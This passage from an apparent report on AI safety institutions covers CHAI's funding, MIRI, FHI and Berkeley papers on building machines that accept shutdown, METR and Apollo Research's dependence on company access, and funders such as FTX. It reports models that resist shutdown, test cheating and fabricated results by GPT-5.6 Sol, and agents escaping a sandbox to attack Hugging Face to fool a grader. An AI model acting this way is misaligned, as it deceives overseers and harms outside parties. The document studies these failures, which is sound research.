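It is hard to tell how much money the centre has now. If the second grant began when the first ended in 2021, the five-year grant ended in 2026, and the Leverhulme Trust's ten-year grant was due to end that year too. CHAI does not appear to have announced a third grant of similar size. Open Philanthropy has also supported individual Berkeley professors directly, giving $775,000 to Dragan's laboratory and $2.6 million for computing to the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, another AI safety researcher. CHAI's website still asks for donations, but the only annual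 report in its menu covers the year to May 2023. Outsiders can learn far more about MIRI's finances, from its audited accounts, than about CHAI's.

### Did the new model change anything?

In 2020 Russell wrote that most AI researchers were unlikely to give up the standard model until someone showed that the new model could replace it in practice. He named personal digital assistants as one application that could show this. Two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, the most successful digital assistant yet, which was not built using assistance games.

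Companies usually train language models on people's judgements in two stages. They first fit a scoring model to the judgements, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. This resembles Russell's third principle, but the objective is fixed during the second stage, and the language model can learn to exploit errors in the scoring model. In an assistance game, the machine would keep learning what people want while it acts. If it were unsure whether someone still wanted a set of old files, it could get on with other work and ask before deleting them. Shah and colleagues at CHAI set out the advantages of this approach in 2020, but it has not become the standard way to train language models.

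One reply is that companies' current training methods are a poor test of the theory. Russell argued in 2023 that language models made provable safety more important, because nobody designs them in the traditional sense or knows the principles by which they work. The defeat of the Go programs supports his worry about hidden weaknesses, but it does not show that anyone can build a system based on assistance games that matches a language model's abilities. Until someone does, companies have little reason to switch.

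Another reply is that Open Philanthropy was funding a field more than a particular theory. By that standard the centre has done well, since its former students are in good departments and its workshop is growing. It also compares well with MIRI, because outsiders learned little from MIRI's private attempt to replace the dominant way of building AI. CHAI published as it went, so other researchers can use its methods for learning preferences or finding weaknesses even if the new model never replaces the old one.

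The centre's dependence on Russell is a more practical concern. Open Philanthropy backed it partly because of him, and his public lectures and advice to governments brought it much of its attention. He also directs Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. A March 2026 copy of CHAI's staff page on Longterm Wiki still lists him first among the faculty, with Mark Nitzberg as executive director. Nitzberg can keep the administration going but lacks Russell's authority as a leading textbook author.

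If Russell retired, CHAI's name and workshop might not last. But even if Berkeley closed the centre, most of its people would still have a place to work, because Dragan, Abbeel and the other professors have their own posts, students and grants, and the department would still be responsible for seeing doctoral students through to their degrees. FHI's researchers had no such protection when their contracts ended.

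## The same question in three institutions: machines that accept being switched off

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers at MIRI, FHI and Berkeley all studied how to build a machine that has no reason to stop people from switching it off, even though it cannot reach its goal once it is off. This is one narrow part of the control problem. Their three papers allow a fairly direct comparison of the institutions, although Stuart Armstrong of FHI co-wrote two of them.

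### A button and a compensating term

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Armstrong, gave the subject its usual name. A machine is corrigible, in the paper's sense, if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a machine lets people change it or switch it off, does not deceive them, and repairs its safety devices or at least reports that they have broken.

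They studied a simple case, a machine with a shutdown button. The programmers have written one goal for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They must combine the two so that the machine meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
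4. It builds other machines, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious method is to switch from the first goal to the second when someone presses the button, but the programmers then have to decide how many points a shutdown is worth. Suppose the machine's expected score from normal work is 100 points. If a shutdown is worth 20, the machine will try to keep people away from the button. If it is worth 500, the machine will try to get someone to press the button, and might deliberately cause harm to do so.

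Armstrong had suggested a solution in a 2010 FHI report. The programmers add a compensating term to the value of a shutdown, equal to the machine's expected value from normal work minus its expected value from shutting down. In the example this is 100 − 20 = 80, so a shutdown is worth 20 + 80 = 100, the same as carrying on. Soares and colleagues proved that a machine with this term shuts down when told to and will not give up any of its normal goal to change the chance that someone presses the button.

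Unfortunately, the same proof implies that the machine will not give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control construction machinery. Software that ignores the button would be slightly easier to write, and would raise the value of normal work from 100 to 101. But the machinery would dangerously keep running after a shutdown, so the value of a shutdown would fall from 20 to −500. The compensating term would then rise to 601, making a shutdown worth 101 as well. The machine therefore gains a point by choosing the dangerous software, which breaks the fourth requirement.

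The other flaw is that the machine has a reason to get itself switched off whenever things go badly, which breaks the third requirement. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so normal work would be worth 10, and the compensating term would make a shutdown worth 10 as well. The machine therefore expects 10 if it builds the arm, so it builds it. The researchers thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this. The problem with the construction software seemed harder to them, because the compensation itself causes it.

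They also rejected two other approaches. One was to penalise the machine for deceiving people. The machine would still have a reason to deceive them and would look for a method the penalty did not cover. They compared this approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. The other was to make the machine uncertain about its goal. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and find out what produces it. The machine might not know whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would be certain that satisfaction was the aim, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The following year, Berkeley's researchers built their own approach on uncertainty about goals.

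### Learning to ignore interruptions

Armstrong wrote his next paper on the subject, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. It considers machines that learn by trial and error and might learn to avoid the people who interrupt them. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, going out earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it fetched the boxes.

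Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as part of the world, like the rain. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, judges an action by the best thing the robot could do next. After going outside, the best thing is to carry a box, so forced shutdowns do not lower the robot's estimate of the value of going out. Another method, Sarsa, uses what the robot actually does next, so the shutdowns do lower that estimate. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change to Sarsa, which makes it use the action the robot would have chosen for itself. They also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised learner that can cope with any predictable world a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run that learner.

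The proofs cover only the robot's behaviour in the long run. They also require the robot to still try everything often enough to learn, so the button must sometimes fail at first and become reliable only gradually. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action. Companies now commonly use such methods to train language models.

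The larger difference from *Corrigibility* is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the programmers have written the right reward, and aim only to stop interruptions from distorting that goal. *Corrigibility*, published in 2015, is about making sure people can correct a goal that turns out to be wrong. A robot that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again presumably also has no reason to keep its button working.

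### A machine that waits because it may be wrong

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the machine a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their model is a very small assistance game in which the machine is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

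Suppose the machine thinks an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. The paper proves that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action might be either good or bad.

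Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2, the value of acting alone, only if *e* is below 0.4. Above that, the machine does better by acting alone, and would disable the switch if it had to.

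The possible gain and loss are equal here, so the machine in effect compares error rates. If it acts alone, it will be wrong 40% of the time, so it defers to anyone who is wrong less often. A machine 99% sure that the action was good would defer only to a person who made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake, but find a similar trade-off. They do not think a machine should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

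Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. In the paper's simulations, the loss of value is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from. The result also depends on the machine treating the person's decision as evidence. If it treated a press of the switch as random, it would gain nothing by waiting.

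This improves on the compensating term, which made the machine indifferent to its switch. A machine that values people's corrections should also want its successors to accept them, although a game with one machine and one decision cannot prove this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any machine beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

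### Carey's objection

The satisfaction example in *Corrigibility* suggests a weakness in this approach, since a machine's uncertainty may not cover the mistake its programmers actually made. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the earlier paper but do not discuss the example, and they left errors in the machine's model to future work. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made the objection precise. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of Berkeley's assistance game.)

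In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of machines, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the machine evaluate the −50 as +54. A faulty machine therefore calculates that the risky plan is worth 2 or 54, which is better than the safe plan either way. It is uncertain about what the person wants, but nothing the person says, including an order to shut down, can change its decision.

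In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the risky plan is disastrous, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% can add at most 1.9, and the person loses on average whatever orders they give. If the programmers instead make the machine obey any shutdown order automatically, the person can ask for the safe plan and order a shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the machine works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

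The Berkeley proof is still correct, but it assumes that the machine starts with accurate beliefs. Carey argued that an off switch is for cases where everything else has failed, so it should work even if the programmers have made serious mistakes elsewhere. He wanted a small, simple shutdown module that people could check rigorously, in a machine with no reason to remove it.

Carey's own remedy is incomplete. The faulty machine will avoid the button if it can find a way to. Adding Armstrong's compensating term helps only if avoiding the button leaves the machine worse off, and a machine that could use the button's hardware for something else would gain slightly by removing it. Carey thought it feasible to describe a better system within Berkeley's framework, so he was disputing the strength of the proof's guarantee more than the framework itself.

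Researchers at Berkeley had already proposed a partial safeguard in 2017. A machine would obey for a trial period, check how well its model predicted the person's orders, and keep obeying if the predictions were poor. Carey replied with the example of a machine that cannot tell two actions apart. It correctly predicts that the person will order "the action" and passes the test, but then always performs the wrong one, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the right one.

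Nobody at Berkeley seems to have published a direct reply. The nearest thing is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions that Russell lists among the centre's work. It adopts the 2015 definition of corrigibility and accepts Carey's point that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. That seems right, so although the Berkeley result is a good reason to build uncertainty into a machine, it doesn't justify leaving out a separate means of stopping it.

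### When the machine knows things the person does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, which is least likely to be true of the machines that cause the most concern. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its six authors, including Russell, were all from the Berkeley centre.

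In the main example, a person asks a machine to delete some files. The computer has either an old or a new operating system, and only the person knows which. The machine has a piece of code that works on only one of the two systems, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
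|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, someone with the old system should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average. Someone with the new system should agree, because it is worth 2, so the average over both is 1. The pair can do better if the machine asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code without asking, where the worst result is −1. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The machine therefore acts without asking half the time, even though it has exactly the same goals as the person and the person is perfectly rational.

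If the machine could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that smaller improvements, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the machine defer less. The results never get worse on average, because the two are assumed to share the same interests. However, people want an off switch partly in case that assumption is false, and a machine that often has good reasons to bypass the switch will be harder to supervise.

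*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) continues the work on these games by examining a machine that infers a person's goal from what they do. If the same action is best for two goals, watching it may never make the machine certain which goal the person has. Suppose both goals start out equally likely, and the person's action is the only good one for the first goal but one of two equally good ones for the second. Seeing it raises the machine's confidence in the first goal only to two-thirds, even if the person never makes mistakes.

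### How much the setting mattered

| | *Corrigibility* | *Safely Interruptible Agents* | *The Off-Switch Game* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Workshop on AI and ethics, 2015 | Main conference on uncertainty in AI (UAI), 2016 | Main international conference on AI (IJCAI), 2017 |
| Authors' affiliations | MIRI (three), FHI (one) | DeepMind; FHI and MIRI | Berkeley; one author also at OpenAI |
| What may go wrong | The programmers write the wrong goal | Interruptions distort the machine's learning | The machine misjudges what the person wants |
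| What must be right | The definition of a safe shutdown | The reward | The machine's initial beliefs and its model of the person |
| Result | No proposal meets all five requirements | Proofs for some learning methods | Proof that the machine defers to a sufficiently reliable person |

The three papers had different readers. *Corrigibility* went to a one-day workshop whose subjects, according to University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*, ranged from how society should use AI to how a machine can behave ethically. The UAI conference let authors answer their initial reviews, and AUAI's *UAI 2016 Senior Program Committee* lists researchers from Harvard, Carnegie Mellon, Google and Microsoft. IJCAI (2017) accepted 660 of 2,540 submissions (26%). Its theme that year was autonomy and AI, and Russell gave a keynote lecture, so Berkeley's subject fit the conference.

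The kind of result probably mattered more than the employer, since reviewers at a technical conference are likely to prefer a proof to a list of failed proposals. University researchers do have to publish at competitive conferences, which MIRI's staff did not. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student, and a clear model with a theorem was useful to his career, while MIRI's researchers could spend time on a paper that ended with the problem unsolved. But working at MIRI did not keep them out of the main conferences. ML Anthology's *UAI 2016* (2016) includes a paper by two MIRI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, with Jan Leike. Fallenstein had also co-written *Corrigibility*.

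Comparing Armstrong's two papers helps to separate the influence of the setting from that of the researchers' own views. MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) calls him a MIRI research associate, while the Future of Humanity Institute gives his title as Alexander Tamas Fellow, a post named after a donor. His basic idea, that a machine should behave as if the interruption will not happen, appears in both papers. Working with a DeepMind researcher seems to have changed its form from an abstract goal to learning methods that programmers already used. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the result "groundbreaking" and described it as one part of corrigibility, from a machine-learning perspective. Oxford's influence is harder to find. The joint paper's acknowledgements include Tamas and colleagues at all three organisations, but its argument does not depend on a university.

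The assumptions depend more on the researchers' views than on their employers. MIRI's researchers expected programmers to make mistakes nobody had thought of, and MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* said that existing AI tools were not up to the task. Russell blamed fixed goals, so the natural remedy was to make machines uncertain about their goals. Neither view was confined to one kind of institution. Armstrong developed indifference at a university, and the 2017 paper that generalised Berkeley's result grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI supported. Carey's criticism does reflect his setting to some extent, since MIRI funded it and Nate Soares commented on drafts, but anyone can check its arithmetic.

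The papers' funding also differed less than one would expect from the employers. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, an industry-linked research centre at Berkeley and two National Science Foundation awards. Public awards to individual researchers therefore funded the work alongside much the same private donors who paid for research elsewhere.

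*Corrigibility* has remained influential despite its humble venue. Both later papers cite it, and Nayebi (2026), at Carnegie Mellon, still begins with its five requirements. *The Off-Switch Game* has been influential in a different way, as a model simple enough for others to change one assumption at a time. Garber and colleagues list earlier papers that did so for shared interests, human error, repeated decisions and the burden of asking. Berkeley also had students to continue the work after FHI closed and MIRI turned to campaigning.

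## METR and Apollo Research: independent institutes that depend on company access

The research on off switches needed little more than mathematics and small simulations, so people could do it almost anywhere. Outsiders found it harder to contribute once companies had large language models that could write software and carry out tasks by themselves. Training a leading model cost more than a university laboratory or an older nonprofit could afford, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their finished models on their own servers. Outsiders could send a released model questions, as any customer could, but they needed the company's permission to test it before release or read its full reasoning.

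Two institutes, METR in California and Apollo Research in London, grew to meet the need for external evaluation of AI models. Apollo Research argues that companies will always know their own training runs best, but that detecting a model with hidden aims takes different skills, which a specialist can develop once and use at several companies. An outside evaluator can also read confidential material and publish only a conclusion. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that saw them could train its model to pass.

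### METR's origins and money

METR began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and in 2016 he was one of the advisers who read MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. ARC's own research is mainly theoretical. One line of it, described in *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?*, looks for a way to make an AI system report honestly what it knows. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led a separate team, ARC Evals, which tested whether existing models could do dangerous things such as copying themselves or acquiring resources. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it became METR that December. Christiano did not move with the team and, according to Longterm Wiki, declined to be a METR board member or adviser because of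 his new post at the US AI Safety Institute.

The team had tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, but it could not train GPT-4 further to see what the model might learn to do, and it never had the version OpenAI released. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and the companies had made no formal promise to take the results into account. When people began to describe METR as an auditor, it published a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which called the tests "informal pilots" or research collaborations. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that METR seemed to have had no special access since mid-2023.

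Access has since become much more regular. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models, one from March 2023 and the rest from August 2024 onwards. METR wrote twelve of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could download and test without asking the developers for access.

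METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon" of a model. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. In 2025 it found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. METR now wants to assess whole companies as well as single models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer regularly and combine the results into a public account of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in early 2026.

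METR does not accept money from AI companies, and its rules bar gifts from employees of frontier companies, so it depends on donors. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme at the conference organiser TED. Later donors include the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly nine times what MIRI spent in 2025.

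One large exception to the rule is that companies give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using a model. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR also has to pay enough to attract people the companies would like to hire. Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, that METR needs such people because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models.

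### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo started in May 2023 with a team of eight. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, its director, Marius Hobbhahn (2023), wrote that it would concentrate on deception, in which a model pretends to share its makers' aims. ARC Evals was examining many dangerous abilities, and Apollo wanted to study one problem in more depth. It planned to test models' behaviour and to do interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a neural network. To avoid creating a dangerous model by accident, it would usually test the components of deception separately, such as whether a model has goals, can plan towards them and understands its own situation. Hobbhahn expected that sufficiently capable models would fool every test of behaviour. Evaluators would then have to look inside the models, and they would depend on the companies for that access.

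Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was Apollo's legal host, much as Effective Ventures was for GovAI. Apollo was $1.4 million short of what it needed for its first year. It intended to leave its host within six to twelve months but had not decided whether to become a charity or a company. Hobbhahn thought auditing might one day bring in money, but warned that trying to maximise profits from it would create "obvious perverse incentives". He wrote that donors or governments would ideally pay for everything.

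Apollo left only in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits for its shareholders but must weigh them against a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y and set up a team to sell safety tools, including Watcher, which monitors coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Apollo paid the old nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, and donors still support its governance work and some of its research.

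To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved a board seat for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who said that OpenAI was marginalising its safety staff. He holds one of three seats. If the board grows to six, a second mission director will join, but the other four members could still outvote them. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

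METR and Apollo have opposite rules about payment. Apollo generally asks the companies it tests to pay a market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out both fees that depend on the result and other grants or investments from those companies. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation.

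These rules predate the change of legal form. The published version does not mention product sales, but Apollo has published only some details of its policy, so the full text may cover them. Apollo has said that its first customers will be leading developers or users of AI agents, and some of these may also be companies whose models it tests. Accounting firms had the same conflict of interest when they sold consultancy to businesses they audited.

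### One test, from access to release

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, and METR (2026) described the terms. OpenAI decided what METR could see. It provided remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not say how long it had. Outside evaluators have had from less than a week before a release to more than four working weeks.

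METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on public facts, but OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also has its own rules to prevent leaks. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted even among METR's staff.

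When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
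|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

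OpenAI released the model to selected partners on 26 June, the same day that METR published its account. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in its own documentation that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. There is no sign that METR's finding delayed the release.

### What happened in July

METR found the cheating partly reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught this fairly open misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, so METR thought it would probably notice something worse.

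Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that agents OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment. They began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 8 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. An internal prototype led the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The activity leading up to it had begun in May, before METR published its evaluation.

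METR had warned in June that testing a model before release could not confirm how well a company's monitoring worked, because that would take deep access to internal systems. It had also argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before the public used them. But it had still offered the reassurance without the access needed to check it.

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software for a cybersecurity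 test worked, so that they could fool it into accepting their answers. The common account was that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but they had found a way to produce them within hours of meeting on the board.

OpenAI set narrow terms for this work. It had planned for two days and invited the researchers back twice when the data was inadequate. Forlini reports that it asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at the discussion site LessWrong objected that the researchers could answer only seven agreed questions. The researchers also could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated. They had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, using tokens worth about $400,000 at list prices. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this reading, although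 it had taken a small part in the attack. METR reported that one analysis agent's summary was misleading because it did not make clear that an agent's code submission was malicious and deceptive.

OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions for METR's investigation, which did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. One reader concluded that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could remove material before publication and could decide not to invite METR back or give it free tokens. That conclusion goes too far, since the findings were unflattering to OpenAI and METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

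### How far the evaluators disagree with companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety reports are a better test of its independence, because METR had to judge a company's own argument. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions (METR, 2026). METR found weak reasoning in several places and some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It also thought the model might have behaved better in those tests because it recognised them as tests.

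A second review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, citing a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that one missing answer had been counted as a "no". It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and also published a review of the expected revision, but recommended reading the original.

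In both cases METR criticised the evidence but agreed that the risk was very low, and it reached a similarly reassuring conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have been right each time. In May it had other evidence, including its own tests, that Opus 4.6 was incapable of such research in key areas. But an evaluator that wanted to keep its access might also criticise a company's methods while accepting its conclusion, so these reviews cannot establish whether METR is independent. If METR publicly rejected a company's overall conclusion and still received the next model, that would be much stronger evidence of independence.

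Staff moving between companies and evaluators create a subtler conflict of interest. Both recruit from the same small group, partly through the same mentoring programmes, and both of METR's early leaders came from OpenAI. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports, and Apollo's rule on financial interests should cover former company employees who still own shares. Neither measure does much about evaluators who hope to work for a company later. However, a company could more easily mislead evaluators who have never trained a large model.

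Evaluators and companies also do research together. In July 2026 Apollo and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study of whether training teaches models to please whatever grades them. This is hard to tell because a model that learns its grader likes a certain style of code, and starts to use it, may be trying to please the grader or may assume that the user wants the same style. The researchers therefore used invented documents to teach models that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another. When they tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run without safety training, the later versions sided more with the grader.

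Apollo could have designed this experiment alone, but only OpenAI had the unreleased versions of o3. The result is not good publicity for OpenAI, so joint work does not necessarily suppress bad news. But it means Apollo's researchers write papers with people whose models Apollo also evaluates, and whose help they may need for their next experiment.

Both institutes have asked for more access since the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught it, and that evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. METR has tried this for short periods. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring for a report in March, and a METR and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI for a report in October. They found new weaknesses in both cases, and METR disclosed them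 publicly. Permanent access would let evaluators see problems during training, but they would also work more closely with the staff they were judging, and the company could still ask them to leave.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also favours testing during training and after release. Like METR and Apollo, it has relied on companies' cooperation to see unreleased models, but the British government could pass a law requiring companies to give it access.

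## Who pays, and how much independence the money leaves

METR has a rule against taking money from companies, so it depends on donors, like most of the organisations described so far. Several of those donors have also invested in AI companies.

### Early patrons

Before 2015 the field had no large funder. MIRI relied on its readers and a few wealthy supporters, chiefly Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Thiel later stopped giving and publicly criticized the people he had supported. Tallinn gave more, and since 2019 he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each of the fund's recommenders estimates how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant, and software uses these estimates to divide the money. One enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get an unusual project funded. The fund gave about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*,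 a digest for applicants and donors. Tallinn also announces what he would like to support, including speed limits and off-switches for AI.

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. The charity held an open competition and that summer awarded about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 of the nearly 300 projects that applied. Most of the winners worked at universities. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed that the winners spent none of the money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The charity's next competition, in 2018, awarded only about $2 million, so many of the academics who wanted to continue needed another funder.

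The obvious candidate for a funder was Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, advised against giving to MIRI, and he made AI a priority only after looking into it for several years. The organisation has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014 (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

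### The FTX collapse

For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund rivaled Open Philanthropy as a funder. It gave away money that Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had apparently made from FTX, their cryptocurrency exchange. The fund opened in February and planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to more than 250 grants and investments in several subjects, including AI safety. It also gave more than 100 outsiders budgets to make grants of their own. Much of the money went to individuals and new groups that had no other funder.

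On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Grantees who already had their money might have to return it, because American bankruptcy law allows the people winding up a company to demand back certain payments from the previous two years, including gifts it made while insolvent. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split, said it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, GovAI's host, eventually agreed to repay about $27 million. In 2023 FTX's lawyers went to court for the records of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received $6.5 million.

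Other funders filled part of the gap. Tallinn's fund offered faster grants, and Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX money. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new funding commitments for work on long-term risks while it assessed how much more it would have to fund. The collapse therefore hurt even organisations that had never received money from FTX.

Effective altruists in AI safety have had little choice but to rely heavily on one funder, although the head of an animal charity told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, provided about 72% of the $554 million that *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for that year.

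### How the largest funder chooses

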